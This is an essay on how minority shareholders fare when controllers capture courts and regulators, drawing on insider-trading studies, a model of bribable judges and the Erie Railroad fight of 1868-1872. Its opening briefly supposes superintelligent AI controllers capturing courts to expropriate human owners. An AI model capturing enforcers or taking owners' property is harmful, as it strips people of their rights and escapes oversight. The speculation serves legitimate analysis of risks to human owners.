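# Minority Shareholder Protection When Controllers Dominate Courts and Regulators, and What It Implies for Human Owners Under Superintelligent AI

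## What investor protection is and why it needs an enforcer

Investor protection is the set of laws, courts, regulators and market rules that stop the people who run a firm from keeping money that belongs to its other owners. Most shareholders depend on it because they own only a small share of a company and have no say in what it does.

People who imagine an economy in which AI systems do most of the work often put humans in the same position. Humans would own the shares, AIs would run the firms, and dividends would replace wages. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, argues that once AIs outcompete people economically, humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. Shares that have grown a thousandfold, or a basic income funded by taxing AIs, can support people only if the law still compels payment. Patel also thinks that AIs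 would mostly find it in their interest to stay within the law, but that is a separate claim about their motives. The analogy compares only the position of a human with an index fund in that economy to that of a small shareholder today.

Small shareholders do reasonably well in many countries today, which makes them an attractive comparison for human owners under superintelligent AI. But in those countries, the human managers and owners they hold claims against mostly cannot tell a court what to decide. A superintelligent AI would be far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks, including law, politics and persuasion, and it might gain control of the courts. Human controllers have sometimes done this, so there is some history to examine.

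### Owning and deciding

A share usually carries both cash-flow rights, which are a claim to part of the firm's profits, and control rights, which are the power to direct the firm and its assets. A person can control a firm without having a claim to most of its profits. For example, a founder with 30% of the votes will often win votes at shareholders' meetings if the other 70% belongs to thousands of people who never turn up. "Controller" here means whoever decides what the firm does, whether a person, a group or an AI system, and however little of it they own. A minority shareholder is a shareholder who cannot decide what the firm does, so minority shareholders may together own most of the firm.

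*Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (Fox and Heller, 2000) gives two conditions for a well-governed firm. Its managers must maximise what remains after the firm has paid for its inputs, and they must distribute it pro rata, in proportion to shareholdings. Investor protection is mostly about the second condition.

Suppose a controller owns 30 of a firm's 100 shares, and the firm makes a profit of 100. If the profit is distributed in proportion to shares, he receives 30 and the other owners receive 70. If he instead has the firm buy supplies at a price inflated by 100 from a company he alone owns, the whole profit moves to that company. He gives up a dividend of 30 to collect 100, so he is 70 better off and the other owners are 70 worse off. This is self-dealing, a transaction between the firm and its controller on terms that favour the controller. He gains more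 from it when he owns less of the firm. With a 10% stake, he would gain 90.

Dilution has a similar result but doesn't reduce the firm's profit. The controller has the firm issue 100 new shares to him for next to nothing, so he now holds 130 of 200 shares. The other owners still have their 70 shares, but their portion of a profit of 100 falls from 70 to 35. Both methods are forms of expropriation, which also includes outright seizure and changes in the law that take value from owners.

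Controllers face some restraint even without a court. Investors buy shares because they expect eventual distributions, so a firm that cheats its shareholders will find it harder to sell new shares. That concern restrains only a controller who expects to need investors' money again. Fox and Heller point out that unpunished cheating also makes investors wary of every other firm under the same legal system, so controllers as a group lose from it even though each gains from his own cheating.

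### From a right to a payment

Legally, the missing 70 still belongs to the other owners. To get it back, they need an enforcer, meaning anyone who can make a controller obey a rule, such as a court, regulator, prosecutor, stock exchange or foreign tribunal. They also need four things to happen in order.

Someone has to detect the wrong, because an owner who cannot see that the 100 is gone will not complain. The controller keeps the books, and on paper an inflated supply contract looks much like a fairly priced one. According to Fox and Heller, most income statements and balance sheets in Russia in the 1990s were fictional, partly because managers were hiding their thefts from outside shareholders and from others who might have wanted to steal the same assets.

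Someone has to sue or prosecute. The holder of a single share in the example has lost 1 and will not spend 20 on a lawyer to recover it. So the case depends on a large shareholder, on lawyers who can pool many small claims, or on a public prosecutor. A controller can buy out or frighten the one shareholder with enough money to fight, and can keep the prosecutor occupied with other matters.

To protect the other owners, a court has to rule against the controller. The obvious danger is capture, in which an enforcer serves the party it should restrain. A controller can capture a court crudely, through bribes or threats. A judge may also depend on the controller's friends for promotion, or simply believe the controller's better-prepared story, with the same result for the other owners.

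Finally, someone has to enforce the judgment, such as a bailiff who freezes an account or a registrar who cancels the new shares. If the controller has moved the money abroad, or the police answer to him, the owners recover nothing even though they won their case.

The chances of getting through these steps multiply. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the one before it did, the owners recover their money about 66% of the time. If each succeeds half the time, they recover it about 6% of the time. If the controller can block any one step, they recover nothing, however honest everyone else in the chain is, so having good judges is not enough to protect them.

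The same sum shows what a penalty has to do. Let *p* be the chance that all four steps succeed, and suppose that a controller who loses must return the 100 and pay a fine *F*. His expected gain from the supply contract is

70 × (1 − *p*) − *F* × *p*

Without a fine, cheating pays on average whenever *p* is below 1, because the controller keeps 70 if he gets away with it and ends up where he started if he doesn't. To deter him, the fine must exceed 70 × (1 − *p*) / *p*, which is about 37 when each step works nine times in ten and 1,050 when each works half the time. At *p* = 0, no fine deters him. This calculation is crude and treats *p* as fixed for a given country, but a rich enough controller will try to lower it. Models of bribed judges start from that possibility.

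### Passing a law and enforcing it

If this picture is right, a new law should do little for outside investors until somebody enforces it. Insider trading offers a test, because countries often banned it long before they first prosecuted anyone for it. An insider trades on information about a company that the public does not have, at the expense of the people on the other side of the trade. Insider trading differs from self-dealing, but outside shareholders are among the victims of both.

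Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, counted 103 countries with stock markets. Of these, 87 had a law against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under it. Before 1990, 34 had a law and 9 had prosecuted someone. According to their follow-up paper, *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (2009), Sweden passed its law in 1971 but did not enforce it until 1990, and Malaysia passed its law in 1973 but did not enforce it until 1996. Mexico had not enforced its 1975 law by the end of 1998.

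Bhattacharya and Daouk measured investors' confidence by the cost of equity, the return that shareholders require for holding a country's shares. Investors who expect to be cheated pay less for the same prospective profit, so firms have to sell a larger stake to raise a given sum. The data covered monthly returns on 55 stock markets, 22 developed and 33 emerging, for various periods between 1969 and 1998. Bhattacharya and Daouk removed the part of the return that compensates for risk and examined the rest. With other influences controlled for, the cost of equity did not change after a country introduced a law, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution.

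The Economist's *The cost of inequity* (2000), reporting on the working paper, put the average fall in the cost of equity at 5%, but left it unclear whether this meant a twentieth of the cost or five percentage points a year. If shareholders had required a 10% return, they would now require 9.5% on the first reading and 5% on the second. The magazine valued the gain at about $1.75 trillion, or 5% of the world's stock-market capitalisation, which fits the first reading better. It also reported that the laws alone seemed to lower the cost of equity in the raw comparison, but that this effect vanished once the economists controlled for how easily shares trade in each market. Results that change this much with the choice of controls deserve some caution.

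Bhattacharya and Daouk later acknowledged two weaknesses in their 2002 tests. The tests examined the law and its enforcement separately, and they did not account for the possibility that changes in the cost of equity lead countries to pass or enforce such laws. In the follow-up, they put both variables into one system of equations and let laws and prosecutions depend on the past cost of equity, corruption, law and order, and the quality of the bureaucracy. Enforcement was still associated with a lower cost of equity. In emerging markets, an unenforced law was associated with a higher cost than no law, while in developed markets it made no significant difference.

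They explain this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not doing so. Some insiders obey a law even if nobody enforces it. The rest then face less competition, so it becomes worth paying for better information, and outsiders end up trading against fewer but better-informed cheats. The evidence for this is mixed. When Bhattacharya and Daouk replaced the emerging-market label with a corruption score, unenforced laws raised the cost of equity in more corrupt countries and lowered it in less corrupt ones, as the theory implies. When they instead used measures of trust, foreign investment or minority-shareholder protection, they found nothing significant, possibly because they had only one reading per country for trust and shareholder protection.

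The argument that an unenforced law can be worse than no law applies only when the prohibited act also protects the person who commits it. An insider who stops trading gives up a defence against other insiders, but a minority shareholder has no self-dealing to give up. The argument therefore does not show that minority shareholders would be better off without unenforced company law. For them, the relevant finding seems to be the more modest 2002 result that passing a law did not by itself make investors noticeably more confident.

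Evidence on a wider set of rights comes from the countries that were leaving central planning in the 1990s. In *Law and Finance in Transition Economies*, Pistor, Raiser and Gelfer (2000) scored how well each country's statutes protected shareholders and creditors across a range of conflicts among a firm's stakeholders. They separately assessed how effective its legal institutions were. The effectiveness of the institutions had much more influence than the law on the books on firms' willingness to raise money from outside. These countries are a useful test because many of them imported whole statutes within a few years, which is too little time to build working courts.

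This evidence is less conclusive than it may sound. A government that starts prosecuting insiders is often making other reforms too, and investors may be responding to those. Bhattacharya and Daouk found that both laws and prosecutions were more likely where law and order had improved. Their statistical correction accounts for such changes only to the extent that their scores measure them. A first prosecution is also a weak measure of enforcement, since it may be a single case against an unimportant defendant. Fox and Heller warn that the number of countries is small relative to the many other factors that affect an economy, and they cite Italy, which prospered with corporate governance well below their standard.

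Other comparisons suggest that statutes can matter too, and that the effect of enforcement varies between markets. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* links stricter laws to more dispersed share ownership, more accurate prices and more liquid markets, although countries with strict laws may also be the ones that enforce them. *The impact of stringent insider trading laws and institutional quality* (Kwabi, Boateng and Adegbite, 2018), which uses data on 44 countries from 2001 to 2015, found that strict laws combined with good institutions and foreign investment lowered the cost of capital. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, which covers 48 countries from 1980 to 2003, found that the first enforcement of these laws made share prices more informative mainly in developed markets, with no significant change in emerging ones.

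Who enforces the rules may also matter. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), whose work Bhattacharya and Daouk discuss, found that markets benefited from disclosure duties and private lawsuits but hardly at all from public enforcement. Durnev and Nain (2007), whom Bhattacharya and Daouk also cite, found that restrictions on insider trading made company earnings more opaque in countries where controllers could expropriate other owners. Durnev and Nain think controllers who lost one way of taking money looked for another.

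Research within a single country avoids some of these problems because the surrounding institutions stay roughly the same. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2023) used 530 investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, and found that insiders traded less aggressively when their legal risk rose. So at least some wrongdoers respond to the probability *p* and the size of the penalty. But these traders had reason to fear the regulator. A country that prosecutes people like them every year but leaves its most powerful industrialist alone would still count as enforcing its law in the cross-country data.

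Country averages therefore cannot show whether minority shareholder protection depends on enforcers whom the controller does not dominate, or what owners have left when he does dominate them. Answering those questions requires looking at particular controllers and the courts and regulators they faced. If protection does depend on such enforcers, it is a further question whether lessons from men who bribed judges and pressured ministers apply to superintelligent controllers, who could offer an enforcer far more and might need far less from the owners.

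## A model of courts that can be bought

When the other owners sue a controller, he can pressure the judge, so his chance of losing depends partly on how much more powerful he is than they are. *The injustice of inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2003) calculates how much more powerful he must be before theft is profitable. The model covers any civil dispute over property between two private parties. It fits shareholders reasonably well if the controller is the offender and the victim is a minority shareholder, or a group of them acting together.

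Each person first decides whether to invest in a project that will return *D*. People then meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to take the other's project. A victim loses *D*, but the offender gains only a share δ of it, because theft usually wastes something. The victim can then sue for damages at a cost of *C*. If a judge rules for him, the offender must pay him *D* and no fine.

### How the judge decides

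Both sides can secretly offer the judge a bribe. No court will enforce such a bargain, so the judge could keep the money and rule the other way. The cheated briber can punish him, for instance by exposing the bribe. *Z* is how much a party's punishment would hurt the judge. A tycoon with newspapers and friends in government has a high *Z*, and a pensioner whom nobody believes has a low one. *V* is what ruling correctly is worth to the judge, because he cares about the law or fears that a higher court will reverse him. It differs between judges, and neither side knows it until the victim has sued.

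A party's *Z* limits how much he can usefully offer. If someone with a *Z* of 3 offers 5, the judge can take the money, rule against him, suffer the punishment and still be 2 ahead. So neither side offers more than its *Z*, and the offender can outbid the victim only if his *Z* exceeds the victim's *Z* plus *V*. The victim therefore wins only if

*V* > *Z* (offender) − *Z* (victim)

The right-hand side is the power gap, the difference between the two parties' ability to reward or punish the enforcer. In this model, the gap depends only on the ability to punish, so wealth matters only if it buys the means to hurt a judge.

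Suppose the offender has a *Z* of 9 and the victim a *Z* of 3, so the gap is 6. A judge with a *V* of 4 gets at most 7 from siding with the victim, 4 from ruling correctly and 3 from the victim's bribe. The offender offers 7 and wins. A judge with a *V* of 7 rules for the victim, but the victim has to add a bribe of 2 to match the offender's 9, so even someone with a good case and a fairly honest judge may have to pay.

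### When expropriation pays

Let *F*(*x*) now stand for the share of judges whose *V* is below *x*, rather than for a fine. At a power gap of *g*, the offender wins a share *F*(*g*) of the suits against him. He gains δ*D* from the theft and expects to pay *D* × (1 − *F*(*g*)) in damages. He may also pay a bribe, but this matters little when *D* is large. Expropriation then pays if

*g* > *F*⁻¹(1 − δ)

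where *F*⁻¹ runs *F* backwards, so that *F*⁻¹(0.4) is the level of honesty that 40% of judges fall below.

For example, suppose *V* is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and δ is 0.6, so the threshold gap is 4. The averages below assume a loss of 100, a lawsuit that costs 10 and no allowance for bribes.

| Power gap | Victim's chance of winning | Offender's gain from theft, if sued | Victim's gain from suing |
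|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | −20 | 70 |
| 4 | 60% | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 8 | 20% | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 0% | 60 | −10 |

At the threshold, the victim still wins 60% of his suits, so courts can fail to deter theft even when they rule for victims most of the time. Above a gap of 10, no judge rules for the victim.

The victim stops suing before the gap reaches 10. At a gap of 9 he wins one suit in ten, so he recovers 10 on average, which is what the suit costs him. Allowing for bribes, he stops slightly sooner. Beyond that point the offender doesn't face a trial. When suits are more expensive, victims give up at a smaller gap. If a suit costs 70, the victim stops suing at a gap of about 3, and the offender can safely rob people he would have left alone if they could afford to sue.

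The threshold is even lower for much of what controllers do to shareholders. In self-dealing, the controller gains roughly what the other owners lose, so δ, which the model assumes is below 1, is very close to 1. The threshold is then close to zero, and almost any advantage over the other owners makes self-dealing worthwhile.

Larger thefts are also profitable at smaller gaps, because the bribes do not grow with the amount stolen. If the victim's *Z* is 2 and lawsuits are cheap, the exact threshold in the example falls from about 5.2 when the loss is 20 to about 4.2 when it is 100.

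### Who still invests

To work out who would invest, Glaeser and colleagues simplify the model by giving every judge the same known honesty, *v*. An investor then loses his project only if he meets someone whose *Z* exceeds his own by more than *v*. Suppose *Z* is spread evenly from 0 to 20, *v* is 5, and a project costs 70 and returns 100. Investing makes sense only for someone with at least a 70% chance of keeping his project, which requires a *Z* of at least 9, so the weakest 45% of people don't invest. If *v* falls to 2, the weakest 60% don't invest.

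Nobody sues in this version of the model, because offenders choose only victims who would lose if they sued. A low number of shareholder lawsuits in a country may therefore mean either that its shareholders are very safe or that they are very helpless.

The model implies that where courts are weak, wealth and power end up in the same hands, because only people who can protect an investment will make one. Total investment may not fall much, because the powerful may take up the projects that others abandon. If a few large firms can run these projects about as cheaply as many small ones, the economy may keep growing, so growth is poor evidence that small investors are safe. A person without power cannot protect shares in a firm that someone else controls, so those shares are worth buying only at a very low price.

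### Assumptions and evidence

The model assumes that victims can see what the offender took. Glaeser and colleagues accept that this makes it unhelpful for street crime, where thieves often go undetected. It is also a poor fit for hidden self-dealing, because a manager with little power can steal from a powerful investor who doesn't notice. So the model probably understates how much controllers take.

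The model also treats the distribution of judges' honesty as fixed. A controller with political friends can influence who becomes a judge, as American industrialists did through party machines after the Civil War. Suppose he has the more honest half of the judges in the example removed, so that *V* runs only from 0 to 5. The threshold gap falls from 4 to 2, and he never loses when the gap is above 5. Part of *V* is the fear of reversal on appeal, so a controller who captures the highest court makes every judge below it easier to influence.

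Power is fixed in the model too, though Glaeser and colleagues point out that people invest in it by paying politicians regularly, buying media outlets and merging their firms, and that they have more reason to do so where courts are weak. The gap will widen over time if the proceeds of one theft pay for the influence behind the next, but the model describes only one round.

The assumption that victims cannot retaliate outside court seems to me the most doubtful one for shareholders.

 

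Glaeser and colleagues suggest that inequality probably matters even more outside court, because weak victims can rarely punish strong offenders themselves. This is plausible for violence, but shareholders can sometimes embarrass a controller abroad or refuse to fund him again, and neither requires a domestic judge. If the offender in the table lost 20 from such pressure, the threshold gap would rise from 4 to 6.

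Some evidence supports the model's premise. Behrer, Glaeser and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Property Rights*, cite surveys by the non-profit World Justice Project of about 1,000 households in each of 102 countries. In the median country among those with more than 50 million people, over half of respondents said that most judges follow the government or powerful private interests rather than the law. In Mexico, over 80% said so. Respondents may be wrong about their judges, but their opinions still matter to some extent in the model, because a victim who expects to lose won't sue.

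The 2003 paper's own test is less direct. If inequality does harm by corrupting courts, it should slow growth mainly where the law is weak. Glaeser and colleagues compared growth in income per head across 87 countries with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 100. In countries with rule-of-law scores at or below the sample average, a Gini coefficient 10 points higher was associated with growth about 0.9 percentage points lower. In countries with above-average scores, inequality had almost no association with growth.

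They call this result only suggestive, because growth, inequality and the quality of the law all affect one another. The regression also controls for no other influences on growth. A Gini coefficient measures how unequal incomes are, but income is only a rough guide to who can hurt a judge, and slow growth is only indirect evidence of expropriation. The same pattern could appear if weak law let the poor take from the rich, which is the rival explanation they set out to supplement. So the evidence is compatible with the model but does little to confirm its claim about bribed judges.

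### Regulators instead of judges

In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that a country with weak courts might do better to rely on regulators. Their formal argument depends on the size of the penalty and does not require regulators to be more honest than judges. A firm can intimidate an enforcer, delay the case or apply political pressure, and it will do so whenever this costs less than the fine. A fine above the cost of subverting the enforcer therefore deters nobody. This limits how well heavy penalties can protect shareholders. Where enforcement often fails, only a very large fine deters a controller, but such a fine also gives him a strong reason to buy his way out.

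Suppose a factory can install a safety device for 10 that cuts its chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. A court that fines the factory after any accident must charge at least 200 to make the device worth installing, because the device prevents a fine only one time in twenty. If the court fines only accidents that happen without the device, 100 is enough. A regulator who inspects the factory and has a 50% chance of noticing a missing device needs a fine of only 20. If the factory can subvert any of these enforcers for 50, it would rather do that than pay a fine of 100 or 200, so only the regulator's rule works.

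If subversion costs less than 20, no rule changes what the factory does. The country still has the accidents and also pays for the bribes and intimidation, so no enforcement is best in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. No enforcement can also be best when subversion costs more, because the regulator cannot tell which factories benefit from the device and makes all of them buy it. If an accident does damage of 400, regulation costs more than it saves once over half the factories gain nothing from the device. Enforcement is harder against larger firms, because the fines needed to deter them grow with the firm while the price of subverting an enforcer may not.

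The advice to do nothing is meant for a government that wants to limit waste. It leaves shareholders unprotected, because the controller keeps the money, but it spares them the expense of a system that would have failed them anyway.

Glaeser and Shleifer's most relevant example compares the Czech and Polish stock markets in the 1990s. The Czech government left securities markets largely to the courts, while Poland copied strict American rules and set up an independent commission to enforce them. The Czech market collapsed amid widespread fraud, and the Polish one grew quickly. Two countries are too few to establish that regulators protect investors better than courts do, and La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer's finding that public enforcement hardly helped stock markets is evidence against it.

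Controllers can capture regulators too, as the economist George Stigler argued in 1971. Glaeser and Shleifer accept this, but reply that Americans around 1900 worried far more about corrupt judges than about captured regulators, and that industry fiercely opposed the new regulation. Regulators may also need a court to punish anyone, but Glaeser and Shleifer argue that a defendant will find it harder to subvert the court when an organised, powerful agency brings the case than when a single victim does. In the earlier model, this means replacing the shareholder's *Z* with the agency's. The change helps only if the agency's *Z* is close to the controller's, and a controller who can dismiss the agency's head has little to fear from the agency.

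### Injunctions instead of compensation

The other remedy changes what the judge has to decide. *Securing Property Rights* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer, 2016), an early draft of the paper that Behrer later joined, compares two ways to protect a farmer from a mine polluting his land. Under compensation, the mine may pollute but must pay for the harm. Under an injunction, the court orders it to stop and imposes a fixed penalty if it doesn't. Compensation requires the court to put a figure on the harm, which a powerful mine can get reduced to zero. For an injunction, the court only has to find that the mine polluted, which is hard to deny when there is sludge on the field.

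Injunctions also stop pollution that does more good than harm, unless the mine can buy the farmer's permission. Suppose polluting is worth 50 to the mine, and the harm to the farm is equally likely to be 20 or 100. Relative to no pollution, compensation set by an honest court is worth 15 on average, because the mine pollutes only when the harm is 20. If the mine can subvert the court, it always pollutes, and the average result is a loss of 10. An injunction without bargaining gives 0, so compensation is better only if fewer than 60% of mines can subvert the court. If the two sides can strike a bargain half the time when the harm is 20, the injunction is worth 7.5 on average and the cut-off falls to 30%.

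In this model, injunctions also remove the incentive to acquire power. Under compensation, a mine that can subvert the court expects 50 instead of 15, so it would pay up to 35 for that ability. Under an injunction, it would pay nothing, because its power does not affect whether it can pollute or what it must pay the farmer.

For companies, the argument favours rules that depend on facts that are easy to check. A court can check whether a firm issued new shares without a required vote, but the fair price of a supply contract is open to dispute. A ban on unapproved deals between a firm and its controller would therefore be harder to subvert than a right to damages for unfair ones.

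However, shareholders are numerous, which weakens the case for giving each of them a veto. In the 2021 version of the model, Behrer and colleagues replace the mine with a polluter who harms many owners and needs the consent of all of them to act. If each owner is available to bargain 99% of the time, a hundred owners are all available only 37% of the time, and a thousand almost never. Injunctions would then block good projects along with bad ones. Regulation that requires a partial cut in pollution can do better. Behrer and colleagues find that the US Clean Water Act of 1972 improved water quality most in the more corrupt states, where the courts had presumably protected owners least.

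All of this depends on the court acknowledging a plain violation. Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer concede that the form of the rule no longer matters when a powerful party can subvert even the finding that he broke it. A captured court can also issue injunctions against the victim. In the fight over the Erie Railroad, both sides obtained injunctions from friendly judges.

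## The Erie Railroad, 1868 to 1872

The Erie Railway connected New York City with the Great Lakes, and in 1865 it took in $16.5 million. In 1868 several groups of rich men fought over it on the stock market, in the courts and in the New York legislature. The main contemporary account is *A Chapter of Erie* (1869) by Charles Francis Adams, a Massachusetts railroad reformer. Adams, who disliked almost everyone involved, relied on sworn testimony and checked it against public knowledge and what well-informed people told him privately.

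### Vanderbilt's purchases and the new shares

Daniel Drew, the Erie's treasurer, had long used his position to bet against its shares. In 1866 he lent the company $3.5 million and took as security 28,000 unissued shares and bonds he could exchange for 30,000 more. He then agreed to sell other traders shares at prices near 95, for later delivery, converted the bonds, and put all 58,000 shares on the market. The price fell to 50, and the traders who had agreed to the higher prices bore the loss.

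Cornelius Vanderbilt controlled the New York Central, the Erie's main rival, and by early 1868 he was trying to buy a majority of the Erie's shares. He could succeed only if the Erie didn't keep issuing new ones. His lawyers therefore went to George Barnard, a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. On 3 March Barnard forbade the Erie to issue any stock beyond the 251,058 shares in its reports. He also barred Drew from trading in Erie stock until he had returned 68,000 shares to the company.

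The directors had already found a way to create more shares. They could not sell new shares for less than the face value of $100, and the market price was well below that. But state law let railroads fund the building and running of their lines by selling bonds that holders could convert into shares. On 19 February the board gave its executive committee vaguely worded permission to borrow. The committee at once voted to issue $10 million of convertible bonds, enough to add 100,000 shares and increase the total by about 40%. Drew's broker bought half of the bonds and had them converted within ten minutes.

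Barnard's order arrived before anyone had converted the other half of the bonds. On 9 March an office messenger left with the books of signed share certificates, and James Fisk, one of the directors, took them from him outside the door and ran off. The same day Gilbert, a Brooklyn judge acting on a complaint that accused Barnard of speculating in Erie stock, forbade the directors to stop converting bonds. The directors would now be disobeying one of the two judges whatever they did, so they sold the shares.

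New York had 33 Supreme Court judges, and each could issue orders that applied across the state, including orders halting other judges' cases. Each side could choose its judge, unlike the parties in the model of bribed judges. If each judge independently had a 10% chance of being willing to help, each side would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one who was.

Vanderbilt's agents bought the shares before realising they were newly issued. Erie stock opened that day at 80, rose to 83, fell to 71 and ended at 78. Vanderbilt had bought 100,000 of the new shares, and about $7 million of his money had gone to his opponents. Two days later the directors heard that Barnard was about to have them arrested for contempt of court, and most of them fled across the Hudson River to Jersey City. One took $6 million in banknotes in a cab. New Jersey's legislature made the Erie a New Jersey corporation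 in about two hours.

Until then, ordinary shareholders had lost less than one might expect. The second batch of 50,000 shares sold for nearly $4 million, of which the company received $3,625,000. Drew, Fisk, their fellow director Jay Gould and others divided the remaining $375,000, a modest amount of self-dealing. The dilution mainly hurt Vanderbilt, because it kept him from gaining the votes he was trying to buy.

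The directors could not safely go home unless the legislature in Albany legalised the issue. On 27 March the state Assembly rejected a bill to do so by 83 votes to 32. Gould arrived in Albany three days later, after the company's president had drawn $500,000 from its treasury. On 18 April the state Senate passed a similar bill by 17 votes to 12. Vanderbilt then dropped his opposition, the Assembly passed the bill by 101 to 6, and the governor signed it on 21 April. Many petitions against a Vanderbilt monopoly had also been arriving, and Adams could not tell how much of the change was due to them and how much to Gould's money.

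The two sides settled in July, at the company's expense.

| Party | Terms |
|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | $3.5 million in cash and bonds for 50,000 shares, and $1 million for an option on his other 50,000 |
| Two of Vanderbilt's allies | $429,250 |
| A Boston group on the Erie's board | $4 million for bonds of its own struggling railroad, with a face value of $5 million |
| Drew | Paid the company $540,000 plus interest and was free of all its claims |
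| Gould and Fisk | Control of the Erie |

According to Adams, the settlement took about $9 million in cash out of the company's treasury. The company recovered some of this by reselling Vanderbilt's shares at about the price it had paid. But the company had no business reason to compensate speculators for a failed takeover, and nobody in the negotiations represented the other shareholders.

### Evidence of bribery

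Adams thought the legislature thoroughly corrupt, but he claimed less than later writers, who treat the bribery as settled fact. The legal scholar John Coffee, in *The Rise of Dispersed Ownership* (2001), writes that Vanderbilt apparently bribed judges, that the Erie group bribed others, and that Gould bribed enough legislators to pass his law. Glaeser and Shleifer, following a popular history from 1934, describe an open auction in the legislature.

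The evidence is strongest for payments to lobbyists. Gould admitted giving one man $5,000 "just to smooth him over", although another Erie agent had already given the man $5,000. Gould also wrote many large cheques in Albany that he said he could not explain. Adams repeats a report that another man took $100,000 from one side to influence legislators and $70,000 from the other to disappear.

The claims about particular officials are weaker. Newspapers accused a senator of taking $20,000 from one side and $15,000 from the other. Adams found no proof that any senator took a bribe, and he concluded that the evidence did not support a charge against the governor. One elderly assemblyman announced that he had received an offer for his vote, but his colleagues had tricked him into mistaking a spectacles pedlar for a lobbyist.

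A lawyer friend of Judge Barnard swore that he had refused an Erie lawyer's offer of $5,000 to get the judge's order changed. The friend conceded that he might have used his influence with Barnard in other cases "on the side of right". His testimony is evidence that people thought access to Barnard was worth buying, but it does not show that Barnard took money.

Barnard's conduct is easier to establish. He put Vanderbilt's son-in-law in charge of recovering the proceeds of the share issue, although the money was in New Jersey and out of reach. When the son-in-law resigned, Barnard gave the post to Peter Sweeney, a leader of Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine that often controlled the city's judges, and later awarded him $150,000 for doing nothing. Most of the directors who had defied Barnard paid fines of $10, and Drew and his main associates paid none. By October, Sweeney and William Tweed,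 the head of Tammany, sat on the Erie's board. In November, Barnard was ruling for Gould. He was an elected judge who owed his career to Tammany, so he could have been captured without a bribe.

### What ordinary shareholders could do

Gould and Fisk took over a company with an empty treasury and refilled it by issuing shares. Between 1 July and 24 October 1868, they increased the number of shares from 342,653 to 577,663 without consulting the full board. An investor who had held 1% of the company in February now held about 0.42%. The share price fell from about 70 in July to as low as 35 by the autumn, partly because Gould and Fisk were also withdrawing cash from the banks to create a shortage of money.

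The April law should have stopped some of this, because it made it a felony to spend the bond money on anything except building, equipping and running the railroad. Gould told a legislative committee that he had used the bond money to run the railroad and paid for the July settlement out of ordinary earnings. That kept to the letter of the law but left the shareholders no better off. The rule depended on which dollar had paid for what, which nobody could easily check. A cap on the number of shares would have been harder to evade.

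British investors bought about 100,000 shares that summer, apparently because they looked cheap. They could try to vote Gould out, sue him or sell.

Voting was close to useless. For the election on 13 October, the company closed its share register on 19 August, thirty days earlier than usual, so anyone who bought shares after that could not vote them. Gould later told legislators that before each election he would issue as many shares as he needed to keep a majority, and that this was his duty because it kept the railroad from Vanderbilt. In 1869 the legislature protected him further by letting the company split its board into classes, with only some directors up for election each year. Even a majority shareholder would then need more than one election to take control.

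August Belmont, a New York banker who supposedly represented large foreign shareholders, sued in November. He asked Judge Sutherland to stop further share issues and appoint a receiver, an outsider who would hold the company's property for the court. Sutherland, whom Adams considered honest, agreed to stop the issues. But about two hours before Belmont applied, Gould and Fisk had gone to Barnard, who halted all such suits and made Gould himself the receiver. Barnard then let Gould use the company's money to buy back some 200,000 shares at any price below $100, although the company had sold them at about $40.

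Sutherland cancelled Gould's appointment and chose a retired judge named Davies instead. Barnard and his colleague Albert Cardozo ordered a halt to this. A federal judge made Gould receiver of $8 million to protect shareholders from possible fraud by the company's own officers. When Davies went to the Erie's offices, Fisk brought in a dozen men to throw him out. The lawyers present calmed Fisk down, but Davies left with only formal possession of the company. Gould and Fisk also sued Belmont for $1 million.

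Belmont found an honest judge, which got him further than most victims of a corrupt court, but he still could not get the judgment enforced. In the model by Glaeser and colleagues, a victim wins only if the judge's honesty outweighs the gap in power between the two sides. The Erie's shareholders had to meet that condition again before every judge Gould could reach. Vanderbilt faced a much smaller gap and got a payment without winning his case.

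Selling worked better, at least for a few days. In mid-November Gould and Fisk drove the price above 60 to ruin Drew, who had again promised to deliver shares he didn't have. They believed about 300,000 shares were in London, but many were still in New York or had come back, and their holders sold. Adams put the pair's loss at nearly $3 million. Some British investors recovered money this way, but only because the men cheating them had underestimated how many shares were in New York.

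Gould kept control until his political protection failed. Newspaper exposés brought down Tweed in 1871, and a former business associate shot and killed Fisk in January 1872. In March Daniel Sickles, a former Union general acting with British shareholders, turned most of the Erie's directors against Gould, reportedly by paying several of them. The board then replaced him as president. Later that year an impeachment court removed Barnard from the bench and barred him from public office, and Cardozo resigned.

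Shareholders removed Gould without a court order, by turning his own board against him. They could do this because Gould needed other directors, and those directors could be paid to turn on him. Removing him took nearly four years and did not undo the dilution.

### The exchange and the bankers

After the Erie war, Americans kept buying shares in companies they did not control, and share ownership spread. By 1913 the Pennsylvania Railroad had 86,804 shareholders. Coffee argues that ownership spread before the law gave small investors strong protection, and that corruption in the late nineteenth-century courts led investors to find substitutes for them. This history is the most serious evidence against the claim that minority shareholders need honest courts.

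Coffee thinks American company law gave shareholders reasonable protection on paper. A director who did business with his own company generally had to prove that the deal was fair, and shareholders could sue on the company's behalf. But a controller could get around these rules by moving the company to another state, getting the law changed or bribing a judge. Foreign investors, who were too far away to watch the courts closely, needed some other assurance.

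One substitute was the stock exchange. After the November panic, New York's brokers ruled that they would not trade a company's stock on the exchange unless a respectable bank kept a register of its shares. The rule did not limit how many shares a company could issue, but it would have let Vanderbilt see that he was buying new ones. The Erie refused to register and was delisted. Adams reports that Gould and Fisk organised a rival exchange, where the shares traded as regularly as before. At first, the rule did little to restrain the Erie, which had prompted it.

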